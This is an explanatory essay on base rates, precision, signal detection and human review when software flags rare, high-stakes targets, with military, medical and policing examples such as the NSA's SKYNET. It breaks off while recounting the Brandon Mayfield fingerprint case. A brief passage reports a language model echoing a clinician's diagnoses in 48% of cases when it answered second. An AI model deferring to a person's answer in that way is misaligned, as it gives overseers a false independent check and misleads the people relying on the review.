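# Base rates and human review when machines nominate rare, high-stakes targets

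## From a scanned population to an approved target: the steps and the terms

Armies, police forces and hospitals use software to search large populations for a small number of people or objects. An army may look for fighters among the residents of a city or for missile launchers in satellite images, a police force for a wanted person in a crowd, and a hospital for cancers among women without symptoms. In many of these searches the software only flags cases, and a person approves or rejects each one before anybody fires, makes an arrest or operates. The approval is meant to catch the software's mistakes. Whether it does, and so changes whom the institution strikes, searches or treats, depends on how rare the real targets are, how often the software errs and how the reviewer behaves.

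Militaries call such software a decision support system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as a computerised tool that provides information to assist a decision. It can indicate (filter and flag information), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. Misidentifying a target can therefore kill directly when an autonomous weapon does it, whereas a decision support system's mistake causes harm only if a human acts on the output.

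Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision support systems can contribute to several phases, so a wrong name can enter the process long before anyone aims a weapon.

### One case from start to finish

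Suppose an army has phone records for all 1,000 residents of a district and wants to find the members of an armed group among them. One resident is a taxi driver who does not belong to the group but drives its members around, takes their calls and often changes his handset.

The software compares the taxi driver's records with those of known members and gives him a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system flags any case that scores above a threshold, which someone earlier set at 0.7. His case is now a nomination, meaning a flagged case that awaits a human decision, and his file joins the queue. An analyst opens it, sees the score and perhaps some of the records behind it, and approves or rejects the nomination. If she approves it, his name goes to the people who plan the strike or the arrest, and someone may later find out that he drove a taxi.

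That last step is the most likely to be missing. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the difficulty in radiology, where a patient whose cancer the radiologist overlooked may walk out of the clinic and the researcher never learns of the error. The same goes for a real member in the invented district with a score of 0.6. He never enters the queue, and the reviewer cannot correct the miss because she can only remove names from the machine's list, not add them. Assessing the result of an attack does not automatically show whether the people on the list were members either, since a strike can hit the man it was aimed at even if he was a taxi driver listed by mistake.

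### Four rates from one table

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 residents belong to the group, and that someone knows which ones. Sorting all the residents by whether they belong and whether the machine nominated them gives four counts.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that actually belongs to the category being sought (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Medicine and psychology call it prevalence. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the machine flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets (80 of 125, or 64%).

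People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. In this table, 36% of the flagged people are non-members, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of the 900 non-members whom the machine flags, while precision is the share of members among the 125 files that reach the analyst. Because those files include both members and non-members, precision changes with the base rate even if the machine's error rates stay the same. A short formula gives the size of the change.

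Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the machine sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. The machine in the table gets 935 of 1,000 right, or 93.5%, but a machine that flagged nobody would score 90%. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* calls a dataset imbalanced when the numbers of real positives and real negatives differ greatly. In its extreme example, 1% of cases are positive, so a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. Many real searches are even more imbalanced. Wolfe puts the base rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

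All four rates depend on how the army defines "member". If it decides to count men who cook for the group, the base rate rises and some false positives become correct detections, even though the machine and the residents haven't changed.

### The threshold

The army can move the threshold without changing the software that produces the scores. If it lowers the threshold until the machine flags 95 of the 100 members, then with plausible score distributions the machine will also flag about 180 non-members, and the queue will grow from 125 files to 275. If the army instead raises the threshold until only 9 non-members remain in the queue, the machine will flag about 56 members and miss 44. No threshold reduces both kinds of error at once, so to do that the army needs better data or a better model.

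No threshold is technically correct, because the choice depends on how many missed members the army would accept to spare one taxi driver, which is a judgement about harm. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 where targets are rare or where one kind of error is worse than the other. The threshold also determines how many files the reviewers must read and how many of those are false positives. According to Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, a commentary on American policing, vendors or agencies set these thresholds quietly, and the public rarely sees or debates the choice.

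### Separating skill from leaning

The reviewer is also a detector that makes errors. Psychologists describe yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence with signal detection theory, which starts from two numbers. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of true nominations she approves, and her false-alarm rate is the share of false nominations she approves.

The theory supposes that every file produces in her some strength of impression that the person is a target. True targets produce stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some taxi drivers look worse than some fighters. She approves whenever the impression exceeds a level that she has, knowingly or not, adopted. Two separate things then determine her errors. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from true targets and the average impression from false ones, in standard deviations.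 The criterion, written c, is how much evidence she demands before saying yes, measured from the neutral point midway between the two averages. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, about 16% becomes −1.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a standard guide, work through the example of a judge with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and c is −½ × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A d′ of 2 is respectable, since 0 would mean that the judge cannot tell targets from non-targets. The negative c means that the judge leans towards yes. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula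 for c, in which case a negative value means that the judge leans towards no.

The theory uses two numbers, d′ and criterion, because accuracy alone can't separate them. The entry on the theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the second says yes to 98% of the old and 50% of the new. Both have a d′ of 2 and differ only in criterion, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second. But averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so most people would conclude that the second has the worse memory.

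The remedy for a target reviewer's errors depends on whether they come from her criterion or her discrimination. If she approves too many false nominations because her criterion is lax, her superiors can tell her to be stricter, and she will approve fewer of them but reject more true ones. If her discrimination is poor, being stricter only trades one kind of error for the other, and she needs better evidence, more time or more training. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that this turned out to be partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to read every image with a liberal criterion and re-read the positive ones with a conservative criterion. Combining a low machine threshold with a demanding human reviewer follows the same design.

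The same description applies to the machine, with its threshold as the criterion. Its d′ is about 2.5 at all three thresholds in the invented district.

The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption suspect for some tasks, and researchers cannot test it with yes-or-no answers alone. Wolfe notes that "sensitivity" usually means d′ in psychology but the hit rate in medicine, so a "highly sensitive" test in a medical journal may discriminate badly and simply return many positive results.

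### What the base rate is a rate of

The system in the district example scores people, so the base rate is simply the number of members divided by the number of residents. But it depends on whom the army chooses to scan. The base rate will be higher if the army scores only people who have phoned a known member than if it scores the whole district.

A base rate is harder to define for systems that detect objects in images, because an image has no natural number of non-targets. One could count every vehicle, every roof or every patch of sand. The US military's Maven Smart System does part of its work this way. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, its computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone video for people to validate. Wolfe describes how medical researchers handle the same difficulty when a clinician marks suspicious spots on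 a slide. They plot the number of false alarms instead of a proportion. An analyst who still wants a base rate can cut the image into tiles, but the rate then depends on the tile size. One launcher in a square kilometre is 1 tile in 100 if the tiles are 100 metres across, and 1 in 10,000 if they are 10 metres across. A claim about an object detector's false-positive rate therefore means little unless it specifies the unit being counted.

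Other software ranks sites that intelligence staff have already listed, such as barracks, depots and command posts. This step doesn't search a population, so the sensible base rate is the share of listed sites that are still what the list says they are, which may be very high. The typical error is also different. It is an entry that was correct when written but is now out of date, for example because a barracks has become a school. Ranking doesn't correct this error, because it puts the sites in order without checking whether they belong on the list.

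### Must approve, or may intervene

Human involvement comes in two main forms. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches a system that will act unless she stops it. If she is distracted or overloaded and does nothing, nobody is harmed in the first arrangement, but the action goes ahead in the second.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these terms to the categories in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One approval can therefore cover many targets, and Just Security finds it unclear how tightly bounded a group has to be. Operators can override an operator-supervised weapon, but it needs no further input from them after activation,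 according to the wording quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The same hardware can often run in either mode, so the choice between them is partly a matter of policy.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though many people believe it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

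A decision support system like the one in the district example cannot act on its own list, so a human is in the loop by design. The human formally makes the decision, but the review may still make no difference to the outcome. Blanchard and Bruun worry that automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output against the available evidence, can turn the human into a "passive approver". In signal detection theory, a reviewer who approves everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ at 0 in such cases. Even if she can recognise a taxi driver, her decisions don't show it.

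The analyst's review raises the share of true members on the list only if she rejects false nominations more often than true ones and her rejections are not overturned. If she rejected three nominations in ten at random, the list of 125 would shrink to about 88, but 64% of the people on it would still be members.

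## What a low base rate does to a list of flagged people

In the invented district, 64% of the people on the analyst's list belonged to the armed group. If the army ran the same software over 1,000,000 people with 1,000 members among them, that share would fall below 2%. With the same error rates, the software would flag 80% of the members (800 people) and 5% of the non-members (49,950 people). The share would fall because there would be 999 non-members for every member instead of nine.

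Suppose the army buys better software, which flags 90% of members and only 1% of non-members. It nominates 900 members and 9,990 non-members. Its precision is therefore 8.3% (900 out of 10,890), and about eleven of every twelve files that reach the analysts are about non-members.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Before it uses the machine, the army can measure how often it flags a known member. The analyst needs the reverse, which is how likely a flagged person is to be a member. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The share of the population that is both a member and flagged is the base rate times the detection rate. The share that is flagged but not a member is the rest of the population times the false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

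precision = (base rate × detection rate) / [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%.

The same rule is easier to use in odds. Dividing the true nominations by the false ones gives

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [detection rate / false-positive rate]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more likely the machine is to flag a member than a non-member. Here it is 90. Before the scan, the odds that a given resident is a member are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. They are still low because, although the flag is strong evidence, the resident was very unlikely to be a member before the scan.

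The table applies this machine to populations of 1,000,000 with different base rates.

| Base rate | True nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of false nominations barely changes, because almost everyone is a non-member in every row but the first. Precision falls because there are fewer members to find.

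The odds form also gives the likelihood ratio a machine needs for a given share of its flags to be right. For half to be right, the ratio must equal the odds against membership, which are 999 to 1 here. For 90% to be right, it must be nine times that, or 8,991. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Before trial, police re-arrest 2% to 5% of defendants for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6.

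### The price of a cleaner list

To reach 90% precision while still finding 900 members, the machine could flag only 100 non-members. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its present rate, and reaching it would take much better data or a much better model.

The army could instead raise the threshold on the software it has. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with equal spread, as in signal detection theory, precision reaches 90% when the machine flags about 370 members and 41 non-members. At that threshold it misses 630 members instead of 100. The true number missed could be higher or lower, because the calculation depends on the far tails of the curves, where a small departure from the normal shape changes the result a lot.

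Recalibration doesn't improve the list either. Engineers recalibrate a model by rescaling its scores so that people with a score of 0.8 turn out to be members 80% of the time. An analyst is better off seeing "8%" beside a name than "0.81". But if the rescaling keeps people in the same order, the list contains the same people, and Pollanen proves that the likelihood ratio at each threshold stays the same.

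### What "90% accurate" can mean

A vendor who describes software as 90% accurate may mean its detection rate, which doesn't determine the number of false nominations. The vendor may instead mean overall accuracy. In the population of a million, a machine that sorts 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly would nominate 900 members and 99,900 non-members, for a precision of 0.9%. If the vendor means precision, 900 true nominations would come with only 100 false ones.

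If half of a population belongs to the target group, a machine that errs on 10% of members and 10% of non-members has a detection rate, overall accuracy and precision of 90%, so it doesn't matter which one a vendor quotes. These measures diverge as targets become rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a machine that flags 90% of members and 1% of non-members has an overall accuracy of 99.0% but a precision of only 8.3%. Journalists reported an error rate of 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that scored residents of Gaza, but that figure means little unless we know what it is a share of.

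### How doctors read a positive result

Doctors face this problem whenever a screening test comes back positive, and researchers have tested them on it for decades. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners. In one question, they described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and asked for the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. The median matches the test's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, so many respondents probably just repeated a number from the question.

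That question supplied the base rate. When the practitioners had to estimate it themselves, they guessed far too high. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 5%, while the medical literature gives 0.2% to 0.3%. Their median estimate after a positive mammogram was 50%, compared with 3% to 9% in the literature. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of that overestimate to the high estimate before the test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports an even higher median among 414 doctors, who put the chance before the test at 10% when the true figure was 0.2%.

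These were questionnaires, and more than half of Morgan's respondents were still in residency training. But their estimates went together with plans to act. In a case where the chance of restricted blood flow to the heart was 2% to 11% after a positive exercise test, 78% said they would treat the patient for it.

Surgeons' results were more mixed. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave 142 surgeons eight short cases, each with four answers ranked by how well they combined prior probability with new evidence. Only 11% gave proper weight to a low prior probability when a CT scan suggested a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. But across all eight cases, only 9% of the answers ignored the prior, and 29% fully accounted for it. Most of the surgeons were experienced academics who had volunteered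 for research, so the average surgeon may do worse.

The wording of the problem affects how well people solve it. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites experiments by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which clinicians got the right answer only 10% of the time when the problem was stated in conditional probabilities, such as "90% of those with the disease test positive". Many do better with natural frequencies, which are plain counts such as "900 of these 10,890 people", though according to *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) the improvement is neither universal nor complete. The same paper compares the clinicians' mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court hears that few innocent people would match the evidence and concludes that a person who matches it is unlikely to be innocent.

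### From suicide tests to computer alarms

In 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen published an analysis of how base rates limit what a psychological test can add. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they had noticed their colleagues tended to treat a sign's detection rate as if it were its precision.

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, summarised the argument for a general audience of psychologists. In one example, a test detects 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a clinic where 10% of patients are brain-damaged. The test's precision is 37%, so a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. In another example, a test correctly classifies 85% of psychotic and 85% of non-psychotic patients, again at a base rate of 10%. It misclassifies 15% of all patients, whereas a clinician who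 ignored the test and called nobody psychotic would misclassify only 10%. A test can therefore be valid, in the sense that it flags the sick more often than the healthy, and still increase the number of mistakes.

Meehl's extreme case was an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without one suicide. Unless it was close to infallible, a test for suicide risk there would have produced almost only false alarms. He added in a footnote that comparing total errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Anyone who thinks a missed suicide is worse than a hundred false alarms can weight the errors accordingly, and the test may then be worth giving.

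The same arithmetic was applied to computer security more than forty years later. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers software that searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and he doubted that some types of detector could get it low enough.

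He also considered the person who answers the alarm, whom Meehl's inequalities leave out. He took studies of power stations and factories to suggest that operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false, though he noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. The operator he describes fails by ignoring true alarms, whereas Blanchard and Bruun worry about one who passively approves what the machine flags.

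### Good test results, bad lists

If an army tests its machine on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the machine will flag 900 members and 10 non-members, for a precision of 98.9%. With the same error rates, its precision in the population of a million is 8.3%. Developers often test on sets rich in targets because real targets are scarce and they want enough of them to measure the detection rate. That is sensible as long as nobody assumes the precision will be the same in the field. Pollanen finds a similar problem in the courts. Many published evaluations measure how well a tool predicts any re-arrest, which happens to 20% to 30% of defendants, and so make the tool look more useful for predicting violence than it is.

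The formula corrects for a different proportion of targets, but not for non-targets who differ from those in the test set. Random residents are easy to tell from fighters, and a test set of them contains few taxi drivers who carry fighters around. If the false-positive rate is 2% in the field instead of 1%, precision drops from 8.3% to 4.3%. Pollanen also shows that the false-positive rate can differ between groups. Where police patrol more heavily, people who will never commit violence collect more arrests and other recorded "risk factors". In a simplified model that flags anyone with enough of these risk factors, the best precision a tool can reach is lower for the heavily policed group, even if both groups offend equally often.

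Often nobody knows the base rate. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day because real figures were hard to get, and an armed group doesn't publish its membership. If the population of a million held 5,000 members instead of 1,000, the machine's precision would be 31%, and if it held 100, it would be 0.9%. In principle, the army could estimate the number of members from the length of the list. A machine with a 1% false-positive rate should flag 10,000 people if there are no members at all, so a list of 10,890 would suggest about 1,000 members. But if the true false-positive rate were 1.1%, the machine would flag 11,000 people even with no members, and the same list would be no evidence of any. When targets are this rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the length of the list more than the targets do.

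Philosophers also disagree about how to apply base rates to an individual case. A man belongs to many groups at once (residents of the country, drivers, people who have phoned a fighter), each with its own base rate. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between being permitted and being required to set one's probability for a case equal to a known base rate, and argues that a probability judgement may sometimes be indeterminate. This is a reason to give a range for a targeting list's precision instead of one confident figure, but it doesn't justify an analyst acting as if the base rate were high.

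Repeated scanning makes a list less accurate than a single test would suggest. If the machine scans everybody once a month, and its mistakes fall on different people each time, it will flag about 11% of non-members at least once within a year. That is about 113,500 people, compared with at most 1,000 members, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged that year are members. Errors can reach a similar scale in air travel, where the European Union screens passenger records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate that a system with an assumed accuracy of 99.9% would still wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year.

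Requiring more than one flag can reduce the share of false positives on the list. If the machine's errors were independent from one scan to the next, and the army nominated only people flagged on both of two scans, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.01% and the detection rate to 81%. The list would then hold 810 members and about 100 others. But the errors are not independent for the taxi driver, who drives the same passengers every month and is flagged every month for the same reason. His second flag adds almost no new evidence. Even if errors were less correlated, the gain would have a limit. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that require several matches before they flag someone. It finds that false positives fall very fast as the number of required matches rises, but that beyond a certain point true positives fall too, and precision may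 level off.

### SKYNET

The best documented military case is SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden leaked the agency's slides, dated June 2012, and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces them. The agency used 80 features of calling and travel to score about 55 million "selectors", its word for identifiers such as phone numbers.

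The model had seven known courier phones to learn from. The analysts held out each one in turn, trained the model on the rest and on random Pakistani phones, which they assumed were not targets, and checked whether it found the one left out. With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, the model also flagged 0.18% of a test set of 100,000 random phones. After the analysts added numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008%, again with half the couriers missed. These results rest on very few cases, since 0.008% is eight phones out of 100,000 and seven examples are too few to measure a detection rate well. According to the slides, an earlier, simpler detector also performed "much worse" once the analysts compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which is the shift from easy to hard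 non-targets.

Critics multiplied the error rate by the population of 55 million, which gives about 99,000 people wrongly flagged at 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that an Ars Technica article raised the possibility that the programme had mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis. Hosni and Vulpiani's *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (2017) notes that 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but not for a system whose mistakes could lead to a drone strike. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the model would have found 500 of them, and its precision would have been about 0.5% at the higher error rate and 10% at the lower.

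Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the agency's assessment was worthless if the agency had tested the model on its training records. This concern largely doesn't apply to the couriers, since the slides show that the analysts held each one out of the training data. It is less clear from the slides whether the random phones used for testing were separate from those used for training.

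The 99,000 is the number of phones that scored above a threshold. The slides show analysts looking at the 500 highest scores, and don't show the agency treating all 99,000 as suspects. The agency had already "tasked" 21 of the 500, meaning that it was collecting their communications, and the presenters took this as a sign that they were on the right track. This is modest support, because 21 is 4% of the 500 and the agency could have tasked a phone by mistake, though some of the other 479 may have belonged to couriers it hadn't yet found. The highest score among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job required him to travel and phone like a courier. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that calling him "linked" to al-Qaeda wasn't simply false, as he had interviewed Osama bin Laden twice.

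Defenders of the programme replied that a flagged list is not a strike list. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says the US probably did not pick targets from SKYNET alone, and that the scores were more likely one source among several for analysts and commanders. Other documents support this. A second set of NSA slides, also published by The Intercept, lists the courier models with other signals, such as frequent changes of handset, and the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) describes "analytic triage" as one of the programme's three processes. Nextgov found it unclear what purpose the scores served.

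The reply rebuts the claim that SKYNET's error rate implies thousands of wrongful deaths, since nobody has shown how many flagged people the US attacked, or on what other evidence, but it doesn't make the list any more accurate. If there were 1,000 couriers and the higher error rate applied, the later stages would have had to discard about 200 phones for each courier they kept. Even a correctly identified courier wouldn't necessarily have been a lawful target because, as Just Security notes, belonging to a suspect network is not enough by itself.

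### When rarity matters less

The argument weakens quickly as the base rate rises. The machine that had a precision of 8.3% in the population of a million would reach 91% if one person in ten were a member, and 99% if half were. Confusing the different rates also leads to smaller errors. Practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study put the chance of pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray at 95% when the evidence supported 46% to 65%. They were wrong by a factor of about two, compared with six or more after a mammogram. Weak tools also become more precise. Pollanen estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, in a Florida county where the base rate was 17.3%. That gives a precision of about 47%, whereas the same ratio at a base rate of 3% would give 12%. The base rate for an army's list of known barracks and depots is usually nearer the high end.

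Low precision is also tolerable when a false nomination does little harm. A woman who gets a false alarm from a mammogram usually needs further tests, and if those are safe and quick, a clinic may reasonably accept ten false alarms for each cancer it finds. An army can also treat a flag as a reason to look again. Low precision becomes a problem when the institution acts on a flag as though it were already confirmed.

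Strong evidence from before the scoring can also raise precision. If the army scores only people its soldiers have seen carrying weapons in the group's camp, the base rate among them may be above one half, and the rarity of members in the wider country no longer matters. But the earlier evidence has to be separate from whatever the machine measures. An army that first selects everyone who has phoned a known member, and then scores them mainly on their calls to known members, counts the same calls twice, so the taxi driver passes both tests.

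## Human review as a second test

An analyst who approves or rejects the machine's nominations sorts them into two groups and makes some mistakes in each, as the machine did with the population. Her review is therefore a second test in series with the first. Many medical diagnoses work this way, with a biopsy only for patients whose earlier tests looked suspicious. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the requirement that both tests be positive the AND rule, or "believe the negative".

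Bayes' rule in odds form applies to the second test as it did to the first. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is the share of true nominations she approves divided by the share of false ones she approves, and her approval multiplies the odds by it:

odds after review = odds before review × [share of true nominations approved / share of false nominations approved]

In the population of a million, the machine's list held 900 members and 9,990 non-members. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of the true nominations and 10% of the false ones, which gives her a likelihood ratio of 9. She approves 810 members and 999 non-members, and precision rises from 8.3% to 44.8%. Her discrimination is good, with a d′ of about 2.6, but more than half of the people she approves don't belong to the group.

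Another reviewer approves 98% of the true nominations and 90% of the false ones. Her likelihood ratio is 1.09, so precision rises only to 8.9%, and 8,991 non-members remain on the list. Her work might still look thorough, because she rejects 1,017 files and is right about 98% of them.

The more lenient reviewer does no better on a cleaner list. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, she removes 10 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 900 right ones, which raises precision from 90% to 90.7%. The stricter reviewer would remove 90 of the 100 errors and raise precision to 98.8%, but would also reject 90 real targets.

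The share of false nominations that a reviewer approves also limits how much her review can improve the list. If she approves 90% of the false ones, she can multiply the odds that a nomination is true by at most 1.11, even if she approves every true one. To bring the list of 10,890 to 90% precision, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 100, so she could approve no more than 1% of the false nominations. Reviewers can move towards the strict or the lax pattern, depending on how many errors they expect and what the machine suggests. An army can tell which pattern its reviewers follow only if it knows the right answer for some of the files.

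### Independent evidence

The multiplication is exact if the reviewer's two rates describe how she performs on the machine's nominations. An army is more likely to know how she performed in training, on the files of known members and ordinary residents. Applying those rates to the nominations assumes conditional independence, which means that among members, and separately among non-members, she is as likely to approve a man the machine flagged as one it didn't. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how far their tests depend on one another.

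Fanshawe and colleagues' data show how badly the assumption of independent errors can fail. In Oxford, 1,309 patients with symptoms took a test for blood in the stool twice. The second test was positive for 8 of the 10 patients with colorectal cancer and 111 of the 1,299 without it, a likelihood ratio of 9.4, which is close to the good reviewer's. But the first test had flagged 129 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of them would have tested positive again, but 63 did. Among patients whose first test was positive, a second positive had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Ten cancers are too few to measure the detection rate well, but there are enough repeated false positives to show that the errors were not independent. Some of the patients without cancer may have been bleeding for another reason, which would set off the test every time.

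When targets are rare, even a weak correlation between the reviewer's answers and the machine's makes human review much less useful. The table keeps the good reviewer's rates at 90% and 10% for the population as a whole and changes only this correlation, among members and among non-members.

| Correlation | Members approved | Non-members approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 999 | 44.8% |
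| 0.1 | 819 | 3,981 | 17.1% |
| 0.2 | 828 | 6,963 | 10.6% |

If the reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the machine's, she approves 70% of the false nominations, although she would approve only 10% of non-members picked at random. She approves so many because the machine has selected the 1% of non-members who look most like members, and she has a small tendency to be misled by the same things.

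A correlation of 0.1 between clinicians' errors and a model's is easy to overlook. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often the two err on the same cases before adopting a model. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians err on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, they would coincide on 0.71% of cases, but they coincide on 1.5%. That difference of less than one percentage point corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

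Two judges can make correlated errors even if they never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues recall a 1986 software experiment that tested 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Amoei and colleagues also cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

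An army's review can repeat the machine's error if the analyst reads the same phone records that the machine scored. In the taxi driver's records, she sees a man who calls fighters, travels with them and keeps changing his handset. The records are accurate, but they would mislead a careful reader for the same reason that they misled the machine. Evidence that the machine didn't use, such as a taxi licence or the word of a neighbour, would clear him.

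If she also sees the score before she decides, her answer partly repeats the machine's. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes a study that reached near-perfect accuracy by combining separate judgements from people and algorithms, but notes that in practice operators usually validate an answer the machine has already given. A person's answer can also influence the machine's. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

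A machine-written summary can leave the analyst with no separate evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about computer code that one AI system writes and another reviews. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. Similarly, an analyst who reads "regular contact with three known members, evasive use of handsets" can judge whether the summary is consistent, but not whether it has left out the nominated man's job.

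### Searches that find lookalikes

In March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, and an examiner wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and, later, a court-appointed expert agreed with the match. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and released him two weeks later, after Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

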